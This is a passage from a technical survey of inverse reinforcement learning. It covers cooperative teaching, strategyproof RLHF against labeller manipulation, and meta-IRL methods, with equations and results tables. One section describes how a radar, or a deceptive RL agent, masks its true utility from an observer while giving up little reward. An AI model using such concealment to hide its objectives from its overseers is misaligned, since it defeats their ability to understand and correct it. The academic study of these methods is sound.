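The robot has no reason to change its responses once it knows that she does this. If she makes one of each, $\theta$ is now between 0.446 and 0.554, with an average of 0.5, so making 50 of each is still the robot's best response. A robot that still expected a literal human would wrongly conclude that $\theta$ was exactly 0.5, but it would make the same items. Here, teaching matters for only 11% of possible values of $\theta$ and raises the expected total only from 69 to about 69.3.

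The benefit can be larger when a demonstration has more to convey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid that watched one path and inferred a reward by maximum entropy IRL, which matches feature totals. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstrator instead chose the path $\tau$ that maximised

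$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta-c\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is the path's feature totals, $\phi_\theta$ is the totals that the robot would expect on average from someone with the true reward, and $c$ is the weight on teaching. In the illustrated case, this path visited both areas of high reward.

Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, the teaching demonstrations led to better robot behaviour and more accurate reward estimates. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which a person usually wouldn't know.

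A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot assumed the demonstrator to be, and teaching worked best at a moderate level. A robot that assumes the demonstrator acts randomly learns nothing from any path. If it assumes the demonstrator is perfectly rational, it expects the same path under many different rewards, so the teacher can't show it which of those rewards is right. At a moderate level, the robot expects different feature totals under different rewards, so the teacher can choose a path whose totals are close to those expected under the right reward.

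### Larger cooperative games

The coordinator's problem soon becomes too large to solve because it has to consider every rule it could give the human. With four actions and four possible rewards, there are $4^4=256$ rules at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to search through them. Suppose the robot's plan $\sigma$ consists of an action $a^R$ now and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each action the human might take. The human knows $\theta$, so the value to her of each action is

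$$Q_H(s,a^H,\sigma)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

where $s$ now includes $\theta$ and $\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$ is the value of following the further plan from $s'$. An algorithm that works backwards from the end already has these values, so it can calculate the human's best action directly. It can also assume a human who makes mistakes, such as one who follows the Boltzmann rule with these $Q_H$ values.

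Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking task with two ingredients. With three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved a version with six in 0.31 seconds.

In some solutions, the human teaches the robot without being programmed to. In one three-ingredient version, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). In each round, both players add an ingredient or wait, and they earn a reward only for the right recipe. A literal human picks at random among the ingredients her recipe needs. If she adds bread, the robot assigns only a 60% probability to a sandwich, because a literal human adds bread half the time for a sandwich and a third of the time for soup. In the optimal solution, the human adds tomatoes if she wants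 soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting adds nothing to the sandwich, but it lets the robot infer that she wants one, because she would have added tomatoes for soup.

With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, this solution always produced the right meal, while a literal human paired with a robot using ordinary IRL failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues then paired simulated humans with robots trained to expect different behaviour. The table gives the share of correct meals with four recipes. "Noisy" humans follow the Boltzmann rule.

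| Human's behaviour | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a perfect literal human | Robot expects a noisy literal human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches noisily | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, perfect | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's model of the human. When the human was teaching, a robot that modelled the human as perfect and literal did as well as robots that modelled the human as a teacher, presumably because a clear signal such as adding tomatoes rules out the other recipes under either model.

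### Hiding a reward

A demonstrator may want the learner to fail. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) considers a radar that adapts its settings as it tracks a target. If the target can infer the radar's objective, it can predict how the radar will behave and jam it.

The radar makes a series of separate choices, each within a budget, so the theory comes from the economics of consumer choice. In round $k$, the observer's movements set prices $p_k$, and the radar picks quantities $x_k$, such as the accuracy of its different measurements. It maximises a utility $u(x)$, which plays the part of the reward function, subject to $p_k\cdot x\le1$. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function explains all the choices if and only if there are positive numbers $u_k$ and $\lambda_k$ for which

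$$u_j-u_k\;\le\;\lambda_k\,(p_k\cdot x_j-1)\quad\text{for all rounds } j \text{ and } k$$

Here $u_k$ is the utility of the choice in round $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the value of a slightly larger budget in that round. If $x_j$ was within the radar's budget in round $k$ but the radar chose $x_k$, the right-hand side is at most zero, so $x_j$ can't be the better choice. The solutions form a set much like the feasible reward set. If the radar behaves optimally, its true utility belongs to this set and usually satisfies the inequalities with some slack.

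The radar hides its utility by reducing that slack, so that the true utility only just fits the data. Let $x^*_k$ be the choices it would make if nobody were watching, and $M$ the slack. The radar solves

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_K}\ \sum_k\big[u(x^*_k)-u(x_k)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(x_1,\dots,x_K)\le(1-\eta)\,M(x_1^*,\dots,x_K^*)$$

where $\eta$ sets the degree of concealment, from 0 for none to 1 for the most.

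For example, suppose there are two quantities, the utility is $\sqrt{x_1}+\sqrt{x_2}$, and the prices are 1 and 2 in the first round and 2 and 1 in the second. The table gives the radar's choice in the first round, and its choice in the second round swaps the two quantities. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, the slack is proportional to how far each choice would exceed the budget at the other round's prices.

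| Concealment $\eta$ | First choice | Its cost at the other round's prices | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.67, 0.17) | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.50, 0.25) | 1.25 | 1.4% |
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 | 5.7% |

A demonstrator that goes halfway to full concealment gives up only a quarter as much utility as one that goes all the way. Utility is nearly flat around the best choice, so a small change barely lowers it, but the slack shrinks in proportion to the change. This helps explain why small sacrifices of utility hid a lot in Pattanayak and colleagues' simulations, which had 50 rounds and four quantities. For the same degree of concealment, a radar with a quadratic utility had to change its responses about a tenth as much as one with a square-root utility.

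At full concealment, the radar in the example makes the same choice whatever the prices, as it would if it needed the two quantities in equal amounts. When the observer's measurements are noisy, the observer tests statistically whether the radar is maximising any utility at all, and the radar weighs its losses against the chance of a false negative. Here too, the radar's responses approach a constant as it puts more weight on concealment.

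A companion paper, *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), assumes instead that the observer knows the radar's utility and wants to discover its resource limit. The radar hides the limit by violating it as little as possible. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that make decisions over time and hide which of several known rewards they are pursuing, giving up some of the true reward to do so.

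Both radar papers assume that the radar knows the observer's method and that the observer doesn't suspect masking. An observer who did suspect it could account for the radar's incentives, but might still learn little. In the example, a fully masked radar would make the same constant choice even if it valued one quantity up to twice as much as the other.

### Several people with different aims

When a learner serves a group, each member may want to skew the inferred reward in their own favour. The most developed theory of this concerns comparisons rather than demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models, people called labellers say which of two outputs they prefer. An algorithm fits a reward function to their answers and then finds a policy that scores highly on it.

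Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider $k$ labellers, each with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward across labellers. An algorithm is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by answering as though they had a different reward, whatever the others do:

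$$E\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*,D_{-i}))\big]\;\ge\;E\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i}))\big]$$

Here $J_i(\hat\pi)$ is the value labeller $i$ gets from the resulting policy $\hat\pi$, $D_i^*$ contains the labeller's truthful answers, $\tilde D_i$ contains answers based on some other reward, and $D_{-i}$ contains everyone else's answers.

If an algorithm maximises the average of the inferred rewards, a labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose one labeller cares only about the first of two features and another only about the second. Option $a$ has features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and option $b$ has $(\tfrac34,0)$. If both are truthful, $a$ gives them a total reward of 1 and $b$ gives 0.75, so the algorithm picks $a$ and the first labeller gets 0.5. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported weights add up to $(1,0)$.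 The algorithm then picks $b$, and the first labeller gets 0.75.

Labellers can also exaggerate without giving a false answer. The algorithm assumes that they choose between two options according to a Boltzmann rule, so it estimates a stronger preference when their choices are more consistent. At $\beta=1$, the rule predicts that someone who prefers A by one unit will choose it 73% of the time. If they choose it 99.3% of the time instead, the algorithm estimates that they prefer it by five units.

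A single strategic labeller can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In a simplified version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' construction, nine labellers value only option $a$, at 1 each, and a tenth values only option $b$, at 0.01. Option $b$ also has a feature that nobody cares about. If the tenth labeller claims to value this feature at 10, the algorithm picks $b$, and the group's total value falls from 9 to 0.01. This manipulation works only if the algorithm accepts one report that is stronger than the nine honest ones combined.

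### The price of truthfulness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, a strategyproof algorithm, meaning one that no labeller can gain by manipulating, achieves in the worst case at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice gives the group a total of 9.9, while any favourite gives it about 1. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that never rewards lying must either always follow one particular voter or choose only between two fixed options. Following one labeller gives the group about 1, and both fixed options may be worth almost nothing to anyone. Choosing at random among such rules doesn't avoid the problem.

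To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a policy can raise or lower the average amount of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then depends only on whether each weight is positive or negative. Their algorithm estimates every labeller's weights and takes the median for each feature. To allow for estimation error, it scores each policy using the worst median consistent with the data.

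Suppose five labellers' weights on a feature are −3, −2, −1, 1 and 4. The average is −0.2, and the fourth labeller could make it positive by reporting 3 instead of 1. The median is −1, and the fourth labeller can't raise it by exaggerating, because their weight is already above it. Reporting a weight below −1 would lower the median, moving it further from what they want.

When the algorithm has to estimate the weights from $n$ comparisons per labeller, errors can change the sign of a median and give labellers some reason to misreport. With $d$ features, the most that labeller $i$ can gain is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a constant times

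$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_i$ is larger if the comparisons shown to that labeller reveal little about some possible policies. The loss in average reward has two parts. One comes from estimation and grows as $k/\sqrt n$, so doubling the number of labellers means that each must answer about four times as many questions to keep it constant. The other comes from using the median instead of the average, and according to the theorem it shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$.

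The second part shrinks only if the median approaches the average as the group grows, as it does when preferences are symmetrically distributed. If 60% of labellers have a weight of −1 and 40% have a weight of 4, the average is 1 but the median is −1, however many labellers there are. The assumption about features is also restrictive, because it excludes the choice between $a$ and $b$ above, where getting more of one feature means giving up some of the other.

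In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set aside estimation and found other strategyproof rules for a system that repeatedly chooses between two responses. One rule takes a vote on each choice, and another lets a randomly chosen labeller decide. Neither rewards lying, because a labeller has no reason to pick the option they like less from a pair, and their total utility is the sum of their utilities from the separate choices.

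They also prove that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof if every labeller always picks the response they prefer and the system faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. In that case, nobody can appear to have a stronger preference by answering more consistently. The trained system then gives each response as often as labellers prefer it. A system that always picks the top-scoring option is easier to manipulate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how pooling comparisons implicitly produces a Borda count, which scores options roughly by how many comparisons they win. Labellers can gain by misreporting under a Borda count.

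Letting a random labeller decide can lose almost all of the possible benefit when a few people strongly prefer one option and many slightly prefer another. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited in four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and language model responses, because preferences were not split this way. These data show how much benefit the group would lose under the rule, but not how often labellers would lie under other rules. Another option is to pay people for truthful answers, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces to older work on eliciting opinions that nobody can check. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

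### From comparisons to demonstrations

The voting argument also applies to a learner that infers rewards from several people's demonstrations and acts for the group, provided that each person loses little by behaving as if they had a different reward. Demonstrators can exaggerate in the same way as labellers, by making fewer mistakes than the learner expects, which also earns them more reward while they demonstrate.

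Some lies are harder to tell through a demonstration than through a comparison. A labeller loses nothing by giving a false comparison, but a demonstrator who pretends to enjoy dangerous driving has to drive dangerously. Having to act out the lie discourages it if the learner will act on the inferred reward only briefly. It is a much weaker deterrent if the learner will act on a far larger scale than the demonstration, as when a robot makes 90 staples after watching a human make two.

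The median rule is harder to transfer because it requires an accurate estimate of each person's weights, which demonstrations in a single environment may not provide, no matter how many there are.

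## Simulated tests of learning a reward from one or a few demonstrations

One demonstration of a robot pushing a mug across a table is consistent with many rewards. The reward might depend on the mug's final position, the route it took or the movement of the robot's arm. A learner that has seen many pushing tasks can rule most of these out if the tasks differed only in where the mug had to go. Meta-learning, which means training on related tasks so that a new one takes little data, has been the most common approach to IRL from a few demonstrations. Nearly all the tests use simulated robots and literal demonstrators, usually programs that perform the task well.

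### Adversarial IRL

In maximum entropy IRL, the learner has to solve a planning problem after every adjustment to the reward. This is impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles and unknown transition probabilities. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by training two components against each other. A policy produces behaviour, and a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. The contest between the two gives adversarial IRL its name. The discriminator has the form

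$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)}$$

The learner can compute its own policy's probability $\pi(a|s)$, so it only has to fit $f$. If the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ and the learner's policy visit a state equally often, the best classifier outputs $\pi_E(a|s)/(\pi_E(a|s)+\pi(a|s))$. Fitting the classifier therefore pushes $e^f$ towards $\pi_E$.

The policy earns $\log D-\log(1-D)$ at each step. Since $D/(1-D)=e^f/\pi$, this equals

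$$\log D(s,a)-\log(1-D(s,a))=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises the sum of $f$ plus entropy over a path, which is the same objective that a maximum entropy demonstrator with reward $f$ has.

For the traveller who goes through the town 69% of the time, the best $f$ is $\log0.69=-0.37$ for the town and $\log0.31=-1.17$ for the direct road. The learner's policy starts at 50%, so subtracting $\log0.5$ gives it 0.32 for the town and −0.48 for the direct road, and it starts to choose the town more often. When it reaches 69%, both differences are zero, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and training stops. The two values of $f$ differ by 0.8, which is the true advantage of the town route.

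### When the inferred reward can be reused

At the end of training, the learned reward $f$ equals $\log\pi_E$, the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, so it has no advantage over copying the demonstrator. Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can move to a good place or a bad one. Rewarding the action that originally leads to the good place produces the right behaviour until someone swaps where the two actions lead. The agent then goes to the bad place every time.

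Their remedy is to split $f$ into a reward $g$ that depends only on the state and a shaping term built from a second function $h$:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

They prove that $g$ recovers the true reward $r$ up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, each action has a certain outcome, all states are linked and training reaches its optimum. Under these conditions $\log\pi_E$ equals $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, where $V$ is the demonstrator's value function. Setting this equal to $f$ and rearranging gives

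$$\big[g(s)-r(s)\big]-\big[h(s)-V(s)\big]=-\gamma\big[h(s')-V(s')\big]$$

The left-hand side doesn't involve $s'$, so $h-V$ must be the same in every state that can follow $s$. Because the states are linked, $h-V$ must then be constant across the whole environment, so $g-r$ must be constant too.

Fu and colleagues first tested this on random problems with 16 states, where the state-only version recovered the true reward. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour once the transition probabilities changed. The researchers then used two simulated robots. The first had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved, and it did so consistently only with the state-only version. The second was a four-legged "ant" that learned from demonstrations of running forwards before they shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on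 the inferred reward made the ant turn round and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and one copied from the healthy ant scored −59.

The state-only restriction lowers performance when no transfer is needed. On a simulated runner called the half-cheetah, with 50 demonstrations, the unrestricted version matched the demonstrator's score of 1,811, while the restricted version scored 892.

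Later papers on transfer disagree about the main obstacle. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithms used in training, and reports large improvements from using a different algorithm in the new environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes it to the data, showing that conditions which guarantee transfer when the demonstrator's whole policy is known no longer do so when the learner has only demonstrations. Its own guarantee of transfer under arbitrary changes requires at least two demonstrators in sufficiently different environments.

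### Why mixed tasks produce an average reward

Adversarial IRL assumes that all the demonstrations come from one task. If they come from several, the discriminator sees only the pooled frequencies, and $f$ approaches their logarithm:

$$e^{f(s,a)}=\sum_m p(m|s)\,\pi_E(a|s,m)$$

Here $m$ labels the task, and $p(m|s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ that come from task $m$. If an ant runs forwards in half of the demonstrations and backwards in the other half, then $f$ is the same for both directions at the start. With a hundred different goals in a maze, $f$ vaguely favours the places where demonstrators tend to go. Adding demonstrations makes the estimate of this average more precise but doesn't separate the tasks.

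A learner can separate demonstrations of different tasks by giving each one a context variable, a hidden quantity that indicates which task it comes from or whose preferences it reflects. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) did this for generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against a classifier. InfoGAIL made the policy depend on a hidden code $c$ and rewarded it for behaving in ways that reveal $c$, so that different codes came to stand for different kinds of behaviour. Neither method recovers a reward, because GAIL's classifier is an unrestricted function with no reward term, and it ends up outputting one half for every input.

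### Inferring the task from one demonstration

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, combined the context variable with adversarial IRL. Their method, PEMIRL, trains three neural networks:

- an inference network $q(m|\tau)$, which reads a demonstration $\tau$ and outputs a distribution over contexts;
- a reward $f(s,a,m)$, split into a state-only part and a shaping term as in Fu and colleagues' method;
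- a policy $\pi(a|s,m)$.

The training data are demonstrations of many tasks, without task labels. The learner also isn't given the frequency of each task or the transition probabilities, but it can run its policy in the environment.

Adding $m$ as an input doesn't ensure that the networks will use it. Suppose $q$ outputs the same context whatever demonstration it reads. The reward can then return to the logarithm of the pooled frequencies, the policy can match the pooled demonstrations, and the discriminator finds nothing wrong. Yu and colleagues rule this out by also maximising the mutual information between the context and the behaviour that the reward produces:

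$$I(m;\tau)=E\big[\log p(m|\tau)-\log p(m)\big]$$

This is zero if the behaviour is the same for every $m$, and grows as the behaviour gives $m$ away. The true probability $p(m|\tau)$ is too hard to compute, so $q(m|\tau)$ takes its place. On average, no $q$ can score better than the true probability, so the substitution never overstates the information. Leaving out a constant, the whole objective is to maximise

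$$-\,E_m\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(\tau|m)\,\Vert\,p_f(\tau|m)\big)\Big]+E_{m,\;\tau\sim p_f}\big[\log q(m|\tau)\big]$$

where $p_E$ is the distribution of demonstrations and $p_f$ is the distribution of paths that the reward $f$ implies. The KL term makes the reward explain the demonstrations of each task, and the other term makes the resulting behaviour reveal the task.

Suppose there are two equally common tasks, choosing A and choosing B, and demonstrators pick the right option 99.3% of the time. If the behaviour doesn't depend on $m$, $q$ can do no better than chance, and the information term is $\log0.5=-0.69$. If the behaviour follows $m$, the term rises to −0.04.

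Training repeats five steps:

1. The learner draws two batches of demonstrations and uses $q$ to infer a context for each one in the first batch.
2. It runs the policy with each of these contexts, holding the context fixed for the whole run.
3. It adjusts $q$ to recover the contexts from these runs more accurately. It also adjusts $f$, raising the reward of runs that make the context easy to recover relative to other runs with the same context.
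4. It infers contexts for the second batch and adjusts $f$ so that the discriminator can better tell these demonstrations from the policy's runs.
5. It adjusts the policy by reinforcement learning so that the discriminator mistakes its runs for demonstrations.

The information term requires paths sampled from $p_f$, but step 2 samples them from the policy instead. Yu and colleagues prove that this substitution is correct if the policy is fully trained and the outcome of every action is certain. When outcomes are partly random, their path distribution has the same form as the 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL, which favoured risky behaviour.

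At test time, the learner uses $q$ to infer the context $\hat m$ of a new task from one demonstration. It can then act immediately with the policy $\pi(a|s,\hat m)$, or train a new policy from scratch with $f(s,a,\hat m)$ as the reward. The reward and inference networks stay fixed, so the demonstration only has to determine the context, which consisted of three numbers in the maze experiment. The rest of the reward comes from the related tasks.

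### Four domains and two changed environments

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four simulated domains. In the maze, a point has to go around a barrier to reach a goal. The ant has to run forwards or backwards, one robot arm has to sweep an object to a goal, and another has to push a mug to a goal. The table gives the average score of each method's policy after one demonstration of a test task, and higher is better. "Context copying" infers a context the same way PEMIRL does but trains the policy only to imitate.

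| Method | Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −51.4 | −55.7 | −259.7 | −106.9 |
| Adversarial IRL, no context | −18.2 | 127.6 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| Context copying | −6.7 | 218.5 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| InfoGAIL with inferred context | −7.7 | 871.9 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846.2 | −74.2 | −27.2 |
| Expert | −5.2 | 968.8 | −50.9 | −23.4 |

The context variable accounted for most of the improvement here. Adversarial IRL without it did badly in every domain, as one would expect from an average reward. PEMIRL clearly outperformed InfoGAIL only on the sweeper, so inferring a reward as well as a context helped little in an unchanged environment.

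The benefit appeared when Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration. They moved the maze's barrier to the other side and disabled the ant's front legs, then trained new policies on the inferred rewards.

| What the learner reused | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL's policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| Reward from adversarial IRL, no context | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| InfoGAIL's classifier as a reward | −29.7 | −38.7 |
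| PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

PEMIRL's reward closed 85% of the performance gap between plain adversarial IRL and the expert on the maze, and 56% on the ant. All the policies carried over unchanged from training failed. In the maze they kept heading for the side where the opening used to be, and on the ant they kept using legs that no longer worked.

The remaining shortfall on the ant probably has little to do with having only one demonstration, because Fu and colleagues' single-task learner, which had no task to infer, also reached less than half the score available from the true reward. Retraining with PEMIRL's reward was not much slower than with the true one, taking 5.4 million simulated steps instead of 4 million on the maze and 18 million instead of 15 million on the ant.

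Yu and colleagues also ran variants on the shifted maze. Without the information term, PEMIRL's score fell from −14.1 to −39.2, worse than any method in the table. (The full method's −14.1 is also worse than the −9.0 it scored in the main test on the same task.) A one-dimensional context scored −10.6, slightly better than a three-dimensional one, even though the true context had three dimensions. When they added small random errors to the movements, which the proof doesn't allow for, PEMIRL scored −17.4 and context copying scored −30.6.

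These tests suit one-shot learning well. In three of the domains, the tasks differ only in the position of a goal, and a successful demonstration ends at that goal. The ant has two tasks, so a demonstration only has to convey one bit. In the sweeper, pusher and maze domains, the learner trained on 100 related tasks, and training in the maze took about 32 million simulated steps. The experts were policies that Yu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward, so the demonstrations contained no human habits or misunderstandings. If a new demonstrator wanted something that no training task had involved, such as keeping away from the walls, the inference network could only choose among the contexts it had learned.

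*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the same idea to very large populations, where each agent's reward also depends on how the others are distributed. It also assumes unlabelled demonstrations and unknown transition probabilities.

### Conditioning the policy on demonstrations

*SMILe* (Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) uses demonstrations of related tasks to learn a policy and does not aim for a reusable reward. An encoder summarises one or more demonstrations for both the discriminator and the policy. The encoder is trained only through the discriminator, because the discriminator receives the demonstrator's behaviour directly while the policy receives only a reward signal. Unlike PEMIRL, the method requires demonstrations to be grouped by task.

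In one test, a half-cheetah had to run at a target speed between 0.05 and 2.95, which it could infer only from demonstrations. With four demonstrations of each training task, keeping only every twentieth step, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average. A copying method with the same architecture missed by 0.93, and by 0.34 even with 64 complete demonstrations per task.

Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this to what each method matches. Copying fits the demonstrator's actions only in states that the demonstrator visited, so a small error takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar and leads to larger errors. The adversarial method also trains the policy to visit the same states as the demonstrator. In their view, this matching defines maximum entropy IRL more than recovering a reward does. Matching states also explains why SMILe did about as well when it was given the demonstrator's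 states but not its actions.

In their hardest test, each task was a rule for sorting pairs of four-dimensional points, and a simulated ant answered by walking to one of two places. Each demonstration showed only one sorted pair, so the learner had to combine several, up to eight, to find the rule. SMILe was right 68% of the time. The copying method's ant walked to the targets without difficulty but chose the right one only 50% of the time, which is chance. Inferring a rule from examples was much harder for these learners than inferring a goal from a path that ended there.

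### Learning a starting point for the reward

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used no context variable. They adjust the whole reward to each new task by gradient descent and use the related tasks to choose where the descent starts. For task $i$, let $L_i^{\text{train}}$ and $L_i^{\text{test}}$ measure how badly a reward with parameters $\theta$ explains two separate sets of demonstrations. Their method, ManDRIL, looks for the starting point that solves

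$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. A good starting point need not explain any task well. It has to be one from which a step based on a few demonstrations leads to a reward that explains the others. For simple models, this amounts to Bayesian inference with a bell-shaped prior centred on $\theta$. If obstacles were bad in every earlier task, the starting point can already penalise them, and the new demonstrations don't have to show it.

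The main test took place in simulated houses. The learner received first-person images and had to use five demonstrations to infer a reward for going to an object or for picking it up and taking it somewhere. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by the best policy under the inferred reward.

| Method | New tasks in familiar houses | Unfamiliar houses |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator | 4.3% | 9.4% |
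| IRL, starting from the average over related tasks | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| IRL, starting from random parameters | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| ManDRIL, before seeing the demonstrations | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| ManDRIL | 77.3% | 82.6% |

Here too, starting from a reward that suited the related tasks on average, of which there were 1,004, was worse than starting from random parameters. In a second test, the learner had to navigate among objects in a simpler two-dimensional world. ManDRIL's advantage there over learning the new task from scratch disappeared once there were 20 demonstrations.

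ManDRIL solves a planning problem for every gradient step, so it needs a manageable number of discrete states and known transition probabilities. Someone also has to group the demonstrations by task. A related method by Gleave and Habryka from 2018 avoided the need for discrete states by applying the same kind of adjustment to adversarial IRL. According to Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues, that method took a lot of computation to run, and its hardest test was a one-dimensional control problem.

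### Tasks with several stages

A single context is a poor description of a task such as "open the microwave, then move the kettle, then turn on the light". Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a second hidden variable that identifies which skill the robot is using and can change at every step. A high-level policy chooses the skill, and a low-level policy chooses the action given that skill. Different tasks can share skills, so a demonstration of one task helps the learner with the others. The method infers both the task and the skills from unlabelled demonstrations.

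The kitchen test used human demonstrations and had 24 tasks, each a different sequence of four subtasks. On a scale where the expert scores 400, the method scored 353, and a version without the task context scored 84. Three tests with simulated walking robots showed the same pattern, and the method beat PEMIRL and SMILe in all four domains.

At test time, however, the learner received the task context directly instead of inferring it from a demonstration. The scores show that skills and contexts help a robot carry out long tasks, but they don't measure how well one demonstration identifies such a task. Chen and colleagues scored only the policies and didn't retrain any on the inferred rewards, though they found that the learned skills sped up reinforcement learning in new mazes.

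### Related tasks without their environments

PEMIRL and SMILe have to run their policies in the related tasks' environments during training. This is easy when all the tasks take place in one simulated maze, but a cleaning robot's demonstrations may have been recorded in hundreds of furnished rooms that nobody can rebuild. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that the learner has a few demonstrations of the target task and many of related tasks, but can practise only the target task. Its method, MPG, builds the reward from two parts.

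One part is a discriminator $d(\tau,s,a)$ that takes a whole demonstration $\tau$, a state and an action, and estimates whether someone doing the demonstrated task would take that action in that state. Its positive training examples are actions from the same task as $\tau$, and its negative examples are actions from other tasks and from the learner's own attempts. Because the discriminator is trained on many tasks, it can recognise competent behaviour in versions of the new task that the few demonstrations don't cover.

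The discriminator gives little guidance to a robot that has gone badly wrong, since everything nearby looks equally unlike a demonstration. The other part of the reward is therefore a function $p(s)$ that estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest state in a demonstration. MPG trains it by making $p$ as large as possible on the states the robot visits, subject to

$$p(s_t)\le p(s_{t+1})+\zeta,\qquad p(s_e)=0$$

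where $s_e$ is any demonstrated state and $\zeta$ is the cost of one step. With $\zeta=0.001$, a state from which the robot has reached a demonstrated state in 30 steps can have a value of at most 0.030. If it later finds a route of 20 steps, the limit falls to 0.020. Pushing $p$ up against these limits makes it measure the shortest route found so far.

The complete reward is

$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=d(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\big[p(s_t)-p(s_{t+1})\big]$$

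With Liu and Zhang's setting of $\lambda=100$, every step back towards the demonstrations earns a reward of 0.1. Apart from discounting, the bracketed term is potential-based shaping with $\Phi=-\lambda p$. For a fixed $p$, it should help the robot find good behaviour without changing which behaviour is best, so $d$ defines the task.

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven robot-arm tasks in which the positions of the objects, table and arm varied. It had between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related one. The average success rate was 81.2%, and MPG had the highest average on eight of the nine tasks. The best competitor on each task, chosen separately, averaged 24.7 percentage points less. Five of the tasks give an idea of the range:

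| Task | Target demonstrations | MPG | Best alternative | PEMIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 94.1% | 96.0% | 15.4% |
| Opening a drawer | 5 | 94.1% | 66.4% | 34.2% |
| Sliding a plate back | 5 | 63.9% | 35.5% | 13.3% |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 10 | 90.5% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Stacking blocks | 25 | 61.6% | 25.9% | 0.7% |

Some of these averages are uncertain because each comes from only five training runs. On a door-locking task not shown in the table, MPG scored 57.6% with a margin of error of 32 points, and the runner-up scored 52.0%.

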